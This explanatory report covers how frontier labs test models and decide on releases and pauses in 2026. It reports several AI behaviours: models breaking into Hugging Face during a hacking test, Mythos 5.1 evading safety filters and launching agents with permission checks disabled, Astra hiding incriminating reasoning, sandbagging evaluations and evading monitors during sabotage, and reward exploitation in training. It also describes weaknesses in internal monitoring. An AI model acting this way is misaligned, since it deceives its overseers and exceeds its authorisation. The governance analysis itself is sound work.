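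OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees the Preparedness Framework. The group approves the threat models behind the tests but only recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are written arguments that safeguards have reduced a model's dangers to an acceptable level. In its September 2025 framework, it promised to review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels, and also before large-scale internal use if the level concerned AI research. Internal governance bodies judge whether the case is adequate. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published how these bodies reached any particular decision, so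 outsiders can't tell whether they have ever rejected a safety case.

### Claude Opus 5.5, from findings to safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Those two are the same model with different filters, as are Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work. The staff who assessed it could therefore compare it with a similar model they had just finished testing.

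**Biology.** Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities (*System Card*, 2026). The model's results differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1's, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic thought kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic gave it the same biological filters as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The comparison saved work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", and outside reviewers criticised how little evidence supported it.

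A different verdict might not have changed the product much, because Anthropic plans to protect CB-2 models mostly by extending its existing protections to more uses, and it already describes the biological filters on Opus 5.5 as "expanded".

**AI research.** Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be as capable as Mythos 5.1 or slightly more so, but still far from able to replace its researchers. The model did not meet the threshold because the company's internal measures did not show a lasting doubling of progress due to AI, and outside testers' findings were consistent with that. Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold, so verdicts on individual models can give little warning of where a company is heading.

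**Hacking.** Anthropic's hacking tests had the most visible effect on the safeguards, although the RSP has no threshold for hacking. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in its system card. Anthropic kept Opus 5's policy on which requests to block and made the filters about as hard to get round as those on Fable 5.1. For now, the filters also block more borderline requests, including some legitimate ones. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

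Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability, but it was now offering the public Opus 5.5, which did at least as well on these tests. That decision makes sense only if the filters work. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and helped with legitimate security work most often.

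**Behaviour.** Opus 5.5 got the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. After the attacks on outsiders in the summer, Anthropic broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The good scores did not lower the overall rating of misalignment risk, which stayed at "low".

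**Manipulation.** Anthropic has a threshold for harmful manipulation that is not part of the RSP. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range associated with this threshold on a test of running a covert influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. On the same kind of test, a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Mythos 5.1 and above Opus 5. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic would have had little reason to raise them if the scores had been low, so it needs a test whose high scores it would treat as conclusive.

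METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, also tested Opus 5.5 before release. Anthropic writes that such evaluators contribute to its launch decisions.

### System cards and Risk Reports

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's released models and the riskiest of its internal ones, while a system card covers a single launch. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and includes many subjects that have little to do with catastrophe, such as performance on office work. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also report where its protections differed from what it described last time. A system card describes the protections at launch, so it can't show whether they stayed on afterwards. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not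 been running for its contractors.

Anthropic's system cards assess whether a new model changes the ratings in the latest Risk Report. If the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly, it must publish a risk analysis without waiting for the next Risk Report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, rated the risk from misalignment very low but higher than for earlier models. Three days later, the company amended the document to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The first version could have led readers to think the monitoring was better tested than it was.

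The August 2026 Risk Report covered models and practices up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, at the 30-day limit in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low because of the summer's attacks during hacking tests. It made the same change for known biological and chemical weapons because of the missing filters, and applied that new rating to February as well. The rating for automated AI research stayed at low, but Anthropic was less confident in it than before. According to ai.rud.is, only two of the four ratings went up, which implies that the fourth, for novel weapons, did not.

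Mowshowitz finds it odd that hacking is not among the four. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's list of threats is not exhaustive.

The rating for misalignment depends on an argument with eight main claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, and that its monitoring would probably catch known forms of misalignment. It wrote that the argument would probably still support "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz objects that the total risk can't be very low, because Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk of people deliberately making a model misaligned, as low. Anthropic could answer that it left deliberate tampering out of the total, but the rating would then cover less than its name suggests.

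Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", though he doubts that these labels are strictly distinguished. The new rating shows that Anthropic is more worried than it was in February, but not how much more.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety results with new models. Neither appears to publish a regular report on the combined risk from all its models, including unreleased ones, or to have an equivalent of the August ratings.

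### Four decisions and the part that testing played

Labs have responded to worrying models by adding protections, limiting access, keeping a model for their own staff, or cancelling a release. In the four cases below, only the decision on Claude Opus 4 clearly followed from a threshold in the lab's framework.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The testing mattered, because Sonnet 4, which helped people less than Opus 4 did in the same trial, kept the basic protections.

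It is less certain what Anthropic would have done if the stricter protections had not been ready. The company had invited the public to attack an earlier version of the filters in February, three months before the release, so it did not have to choose between selling an unprotected model and delaying it for months.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the restriction largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. No threshold required the restriction, and the alignment update can't explain it, because that update rated the risk as very low.

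There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders restricted the model because of an ability that testers had measured, but no evidence that they based the decision on a particular score. Outsiders can't tell what result would have been low enough for a general release. Anthropic could also have had other reasons for a small launch, such as the cost of running a large model for millions of users.

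Anthropic has kept Model 2 for its own staff but is not slowing development overall, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Mowshowitz lists several plausible reasons for not releasing Model 2: Anthropic may have built it specifically for internal work, may think it too dangerous, or may not want to speed up its rivals. The decision therefore doesn't establish that Model 2 failed a safety test. Model 2 has a large lead on CoBench and a small one on the general capability index, which fits the first explanation. If that explanation is right, the case shows what Anthropic wants from a research tool but very little about how it responds to danger.

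On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

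Jain's statement is the most direct evidence in any of the four cases that a test result stopped a release. The result also concerned propensity, for which OpenAI's framework has no tracked threshold. Earlier in September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it rated that model Critical for hacking. OpenAI was evidently willing to sell a model with a very dangerous ability behind safeguards, but not one whose behaviour it didn't trust enough.

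OpenAI does not appear to have published the cancelled model's scores or the standard it missed, so outsiders can't tell how badly it failed or whether earlier models would have passed. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the cancellation. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the commercial effect may have been a delay of only a few weeks.

Mowshowitz takes the labs' frameworks "seriously" but no longer "literally". If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the lab to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. If a model is obviously risky without crossing one, he expects the lab to act as though it had. The decisions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra fit the second prediction. He thinks both companies have made mostly good release decisions, but wants them to honour a threshold even when they think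 a case shouldn't count.

His objection is strong. Because the labs are free to go beyond their rules, they were able to restrict two models that no threshold covered. But outsiders can predict such decisions only if they can predict what the executives will think, and those executives may be under more pressure when the next model is ready.

### Time pressure before a launch

Some of the best tests take longer than the time between two model releases. The Active Site trial, in which novices practised laboratory techniques, took eight weeks, while Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after its previous model. A lab that releases models this often can't run such a trial on each one. OpenAI has cited more frequent releases as a reason to rely on tests it can run at scale, with occasional deeper studies to check them. This is a sensible use of specialists' time as long as each model resembles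 the last, but it leaves the lab less prepared for a sudden jump in capabilities between two deeper studies.

Testers can gain time by starting before a model is finished. Anthropic takes snapshots of its models during training and gives outside evaluators different versions to test. But further training can change how a model behaves, so a finding about an early snapshot may not hold for the version that customers get. The results in the Mythos 5.1 system card come from final snapshots unless otherwise noted. That makes them more relevant, but the most important evidence then comes close to launch, when a delay would disrupt the most plans.

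The executives who approve the safety assessment at Anthropic and OpenAI also run the business, so when a tester asks for another month, they know what the delay would cost. The request is easier to grant if the lab has prepared early, as Anthropic had with the filters for Opus 4, because fewer results can then lead to a long delay.

### Models that the staff use first

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During that time, someone could have stolen the model, or it could have done damage if it had been badly misaligned.

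Anthropic expects sabotage by a model to be most plausible at first inside AI companies. A model that helps with research there could influence the training of its successors and tamper with the evidence about whether they are safe. Keeping Model 2 from the public protects against misuse by customers but not against sabotage, because the model still works inside an AI company.

Anthropic now reviews models before its staff use them. Mowshowitz, discussing the August Risk Report, writes that this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key people. The evidence comes mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. As a precaution, Anthropic started with limited use of Model 2 in places where it had better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that, if internal use is the greater danger, the main review should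 perhaps come before staff start to use a model widely.

Once staff are using a model, Anthropic relies heavily on other models to monitor it. One monitor checks the output of most internal users. Another checks both requests and answers in a quarter of the cases where an agent using common coding software might take an action with serious effects. A second stage then cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's own tests of the system it also discarded most of the real problems. Staff read about 50 records a week. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic acknowledges there are simple ways to switch off the monitoring. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, neither mentioned these.

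The monitoring catches some misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally got around safety filters during internal use, and very rarely launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. It apparently did so to finish tasks staff had given it, not to pursue a goal of its own. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. If a company's staff generated a million responses a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 cases daily, not counting any the monitors missed.

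Outsiders may hear about an internal model late. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. The 30 days start at that determination, not at the model's first use, so the delay depends partly on how soon the company makes the determination.

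OpenAI requires safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model, but for a model with High hacking ability, it requires protections against misalignment only before large-scale internal use. This leaves a gap, as does Google DeepMind's condition for AI research. A small group of staff could do a great deal with a capable model before their use counted as large-scale.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier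 models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The article is better evidence of what employees fear than of how dangerous the models are, though some of those employees have presumably seen results that outsiders haven't. Anthropic's answer fits its own account of where sabotage is most likely. If a model is too hard to control to offer to customers behind filters, giving it to staff who can access the company's code and training systems may be riskier.

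## Have test results ever paused development, and can rival labs agree when they should?

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra because of a hacking evaluation. This appears to be the closest any frontier lab has come to pausing development over a test result. OpenAI also halted other training that summer, but mostly because its models had broken into Hugging Face. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a pause for either reason.

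### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI said these included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Software also began checking everything Astra did as an agent and alerting security staff, who could interrupt Astra.

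The halt covered part of Astra's training and internal use. OpenAI's framework calls for a complete halt to development of a Critical model until the company has specified the necessary safeguards. OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and it was specifying safeguards as it went, so a partial halt was defensible under the rule. A stricter reader could argue that a company that can't rule out a dangerous ability should act as if the model has it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

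Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked, so the controls caused a lasting increase in computing needs as well as a delay.

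OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, in two other cases. It paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

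The order of events suggests that the break-in mattered more. On 5 August, the day before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, one of its staff said at a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In September, OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen the systems used for training.

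OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later it concluded that Astra was Critical after all. The restart depended on whether OpenAI thought it could contain and monitor the models during training. If the hacking result had been the main reason for the halt, a worse result should have prolonged it. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

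This was a sensible response to the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their models' misbehaviour. A model in such an environment can learn to score highly in ways its developers didn't intend, so stopping only the release would have left a cause of the problem in place.

### How Astra came to be released

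OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It had decided that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to satisfy its framework. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

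The safeguards had to address both the danger of people misusing Astra and the danger of Astra attacking something on its own. To test for the second danger, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and watched whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

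On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that the lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable, partly because it might recognise tests. In AISI's simulations that month, Astra made more unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models.

Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. It could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI saw this mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, but work had resumed with software that reads the model's reasoning as one of the main controls.

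The Astra case shows that a test result can lead a lab to stop some work and improve its protections. It is weaker evidence that a lab would accept a long delay, because OpenAI finished the protections in under four weeks.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic once promised more than OpenAI did in August. It publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. An earlier version of its policy allowed it to deploy or even store a model only if the model was well below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped the general promise on 24 February 2026.

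Anthropic's reason was a collective-action problem, in which each company acting alone has grounds to do something that leaves everyone worse off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

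Anthropic's argument against pausing alone depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose a careful lab's models add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and a careless rival's add four. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from five points to four. Stopping increases the total only if it adds more than one point to the rival's share, perhaps because the rival gains customers and researchers or no longer feels pressure to match the careful lab's standards. Anthropic has not published an estimate of this kind, so its argument shows only that pausing alone could increase the risk.

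The old promise was also less firm than many people believed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version extended this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to argue for regulation to the US government.

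Anthropic's earlier policy set strict requirements that the company could relax if rivals were careless. Its new policy sets less demanding requirements and promises to do more only in certain situations. Two of those situations involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
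| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

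Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply if a careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic then lacks a clear lead and can't say that every competitor is careful. The collective-action argument describes this situation, which may well be the most likely one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even when the promises don't apply, but it decides for itself, often with little information about what its rivals are doing.

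Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its safeguards in response to a less careful developer, but only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and it keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If the rival has almost no protections, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet that second condition. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

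### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the commitment to pause was binding. The escape clause is a poor defence, since few readers would have expected a footnote to decide whether Anthropic had to pause. The clause also applied only when rivals were careless, while the new policy makes no general promise to pause even when rivals are not an obstacle to pausing.

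But Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the change, came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and honoured it, the company might have fallen behind. If it had instead used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much its models added to the danger. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have led to very expensive protections or a halt.

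They still saw a cost. A company that had promised to pause would have faced scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, if it released a model without adequate protections. An actual pause would have strongly signaled that the danger was real. A report that rates the risk as too high but explains why the company is going ahead anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

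They add that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it thinks one company can't solve the problem. Anthropic's chief executive has since done so.

### What followed when Anthropic met its threshold

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner traces how the wording changed in the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that such a delay in noticing had happened before, and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on a forecast.

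The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August Risk Report implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling in the RSP. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Outsiders can't examine the forecasts behind the November decision, because Anthropic had METR omit forecasts for future models from what it published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic justified its redactions in general by saying the information could speed up other developers.

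The decision did not require Anthropic to stop anything. At this threshold, the RSP commits the company to ambitious security research, thorough alignment assessments and better red-teaming of its safeguards. Anthropic must also keep logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It must report on its progress and have outsiders review those reports. Anthropic recommends far more for the industry, including protections that would hold even against the company's own chief executive.

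Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead could have applied, since it covers models the company will "imminently develop". But Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that no competitor was close, which would have been hard to find because OpenAI was reporting rapid gains in its agents' research work.

Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

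On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This goes further than withholding a single model, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. But the stated reason was general, so it is unclear whether a particular test result, or the threshold itself, caused the pause.

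Halting general release also does little about the danger this threshold is meant to catch, because a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, whether or not customers can buy it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down while METR was gathering its evidence that Anthropic was speeding up.

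Anthropic's investors had reason to expect it to continue development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if that plan failed. He also concludes that the company would accept evaluators on its premises but would not slow down unilaterally. The November pause in releases is some evidence that it would slow down unilaterally, unless Anthropic keeps training at the same speed.

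### Earlier attempts at a shared rule

If labs won't stop alone for long, they need a rule that applies to their rivals too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
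4. Developers analyse the capability and put adequate protections in place.
5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step deals with the collective-action problem, because a lab that finds a danger no longer falls behind its rivals by stopping. But it also gives a trailing lab a reason to report a danger, to halt the leaders while it catches up, so the others would need to check the finding before they stopped.

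Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers take part voluntarily and face public pressure to pause. In the second, they sign an agreement to stop under stated conditions. In the third, they hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. An agreement or a shared auditor would make it harder for one company to ignore a bad result, but rivals that jointly agree to stop work may break competition law, which Alaga and Schuett treat as a serious obstacle.

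In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. This was a promise to pause, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. A year and a half later, Stelling and colleagues compared companies' frameworks and found that hardly any company had written down what would make it stop. Anthropic's February 2026 change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, since the company no longer commits to holding back regardless of what its rivals do.

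The White House has worked on a process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported in August 2026 that officials had briefed some companies on a framework, but that companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would have access to the models or what the government hoped to learn. Such a review could evaluate every American lab's models in the same way. It would also need to specify which results should stop a release or a training run if it were to set a shared threshold for pausing.

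According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June that it would support a general pause only if several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. After the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development internationally. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating across labs and countries.

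### Two proposals from November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes regulating the pace of frontier AI development by law, though Amodei opposes a general pause. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

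The wait would matter most if AI took over much of the research, with each new model helping to build the next. A lab could keep working with its older models during the wait, but it could complete that cycle only about four times a year with a 90-day wait, or six times with a 60-day wait. If each cycle would take a year anyway, the wait would change little.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement between labs instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that labs would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

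Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or fragment, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the fragments that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

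On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and a lab can track it from early in training, long before the model is ready for hacking or biology tests. It also keeps showing improvement after models reach top scores on ordinary tests. But it is an odd measure of how far a model exceeds human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models already predicted text better than people did. Labs would therefore have to set the limit at a score they associate with a dangerous level of skill, and Kaplan's first objection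 is that the association is loose. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned, through later training, to carry out a cyberattack.

Amodei's plan deals more directly with dangerous uses, but somebody must define a "much stronger" model and decide which training is too risky. Those definitions could lead to the same arguments that labs have had about their own thresholds.

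A lab could game a perplexity limit by stopping the first stage of training just short of it, then gaining further ability through reinforcement learning. That would be especially bad after the summer of 2026, because it would expand the kind of training that both companies had linked to their models' misbehaviour. A lab could also train on text similar to the test passages. Even honest labs could get figures that weren't comparable, because they divide text into fragments differently.

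Labs could use a different trick to avoid the waiting period, splitting a large improvement into several small ones. Suppose the wait applied to any model at least 20% stronger than the one before. Five successive models that each improved by 15% would avoid it, but the fifth would be about twice as strong as the model the lab started from (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

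**Verification.** An outside auditor could measure a model's perplexity on secret, newly written text, and the result would be hard to dispute. It would be much harder to check that the lab had no stronger model elsewhere. Amodei's evaluators would have a better chance of finding one because they would work inside the company and could see which models the staff were using. But neither plan would restrain a foreign lab unless the lab or its government agreed to similar checks.

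US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to limit how capable their products can be, that could look like an agreement to limit quality, even if they did it for safety. They could ask the government for an exemption or for a law that sets the limit. Amodei's plan mostly avoids this problem because labs would be obeying a law, and US courts generally protect companies that lobby together for legislation. But passing a law takes time, and labs could start a voluntary pact sooner.

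The two proposals could work together. Perplexity is too easy to get around to be the only limit, but it might serve as an early signal that a lab needs closer examination, while evaluators inside the lab use broader evidence to decide whether it should wait.

### Objections from opposite sides

Some critics think that any pause based on test results will come too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can test their methods only on AI too weak to overpower people, and may not survive finding out that those methods fail on a stronger one. They want an international halt before anyone builds such a system. Evidence from 2026 supports a less drastic form of the objection. A test meant to measure hacking ability caused OpenAI's models to break into a real company before OpenAI stopped its training. Anthropic has admitted to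 investors that it once noticed an acceleration in its own research only after it had happened.

Supporters of test-based rules can reply that labs can base a threshold on forecasts, as Anthropic now does, and set it well below the dangerous level. That deals with slow measurements better than with the objection from Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that anyone knows where the dangerous level is. Their proposal has a verification problem at least as hard, because every country capable of building such a system would have to agree and keep its word.

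David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects for the opposite reason. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Large labs can afford resident evaluators and long risk assessments more easily than new competitors, and a rule that slowed everyone could preserve the leaders' advantage. The suspicion has some basis, since Altman, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's September call to slow down.

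How well the charge of regulatory capture fits depends on who would have to comply. Anthropic writes in its RSP that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and rules that covered only the strongest models would fall mainly on the companies asking for them. The waiting period would also restrict the kind of research that Anthropic has told investors its business depends on. The danger of capture is greater in the details, such as who decides what counts as a much stronger model and who employs the evaluators.

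## Who checks a lab's own findings?

Outside evaluators check some of a lab's findings, with access that ranges from a few days of questioning a model to a desk in the company's offices. The public can test released models and read system cards and Risk Reports, but can't see the full records of a lab's tests, the versions the lab tested without safeguards, or the models that only staff use. Most people therefore have to rely on the lab or on an evaluator with more access.

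### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each adding to the one before, so that labs, evaluators and officials could be clearer about what an evaluator had been able to examine.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Its answers and written reasoning, including from versions without refusals or filters | The standing instructions given to the model, an outline of its training topics, and brief statements about the lab's own results | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
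| 2: partial | Extra training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each answer, and the filters' scores | How the lab ran its tests, and the settings the model will use after release | A more reliable estimate of the model's full ability and of how well its safeguards work |
| 3: full | The model's internal activity and the filters themselves | Complete test records, details of the training data, and rules for staff access | The most accurate estimate, including signs of hidden abilities |

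An evaluator with limited access sees only the model's answers and can easily miss a rare one. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. With partial access, the evaluator can look up the probability the model assigns to that answer even if it never appears, but only if they think to check it.

With full access, evaluators can look inside a model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Researchers have tried this on open models, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed ones. Labs have some reason to be cautious, because an evaluator could use a model's output probabilities to work out details of its design, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. A lab can reduce these risks by keeping the model on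 its own servers and recording what evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues concluded that labs could already offer partial access.

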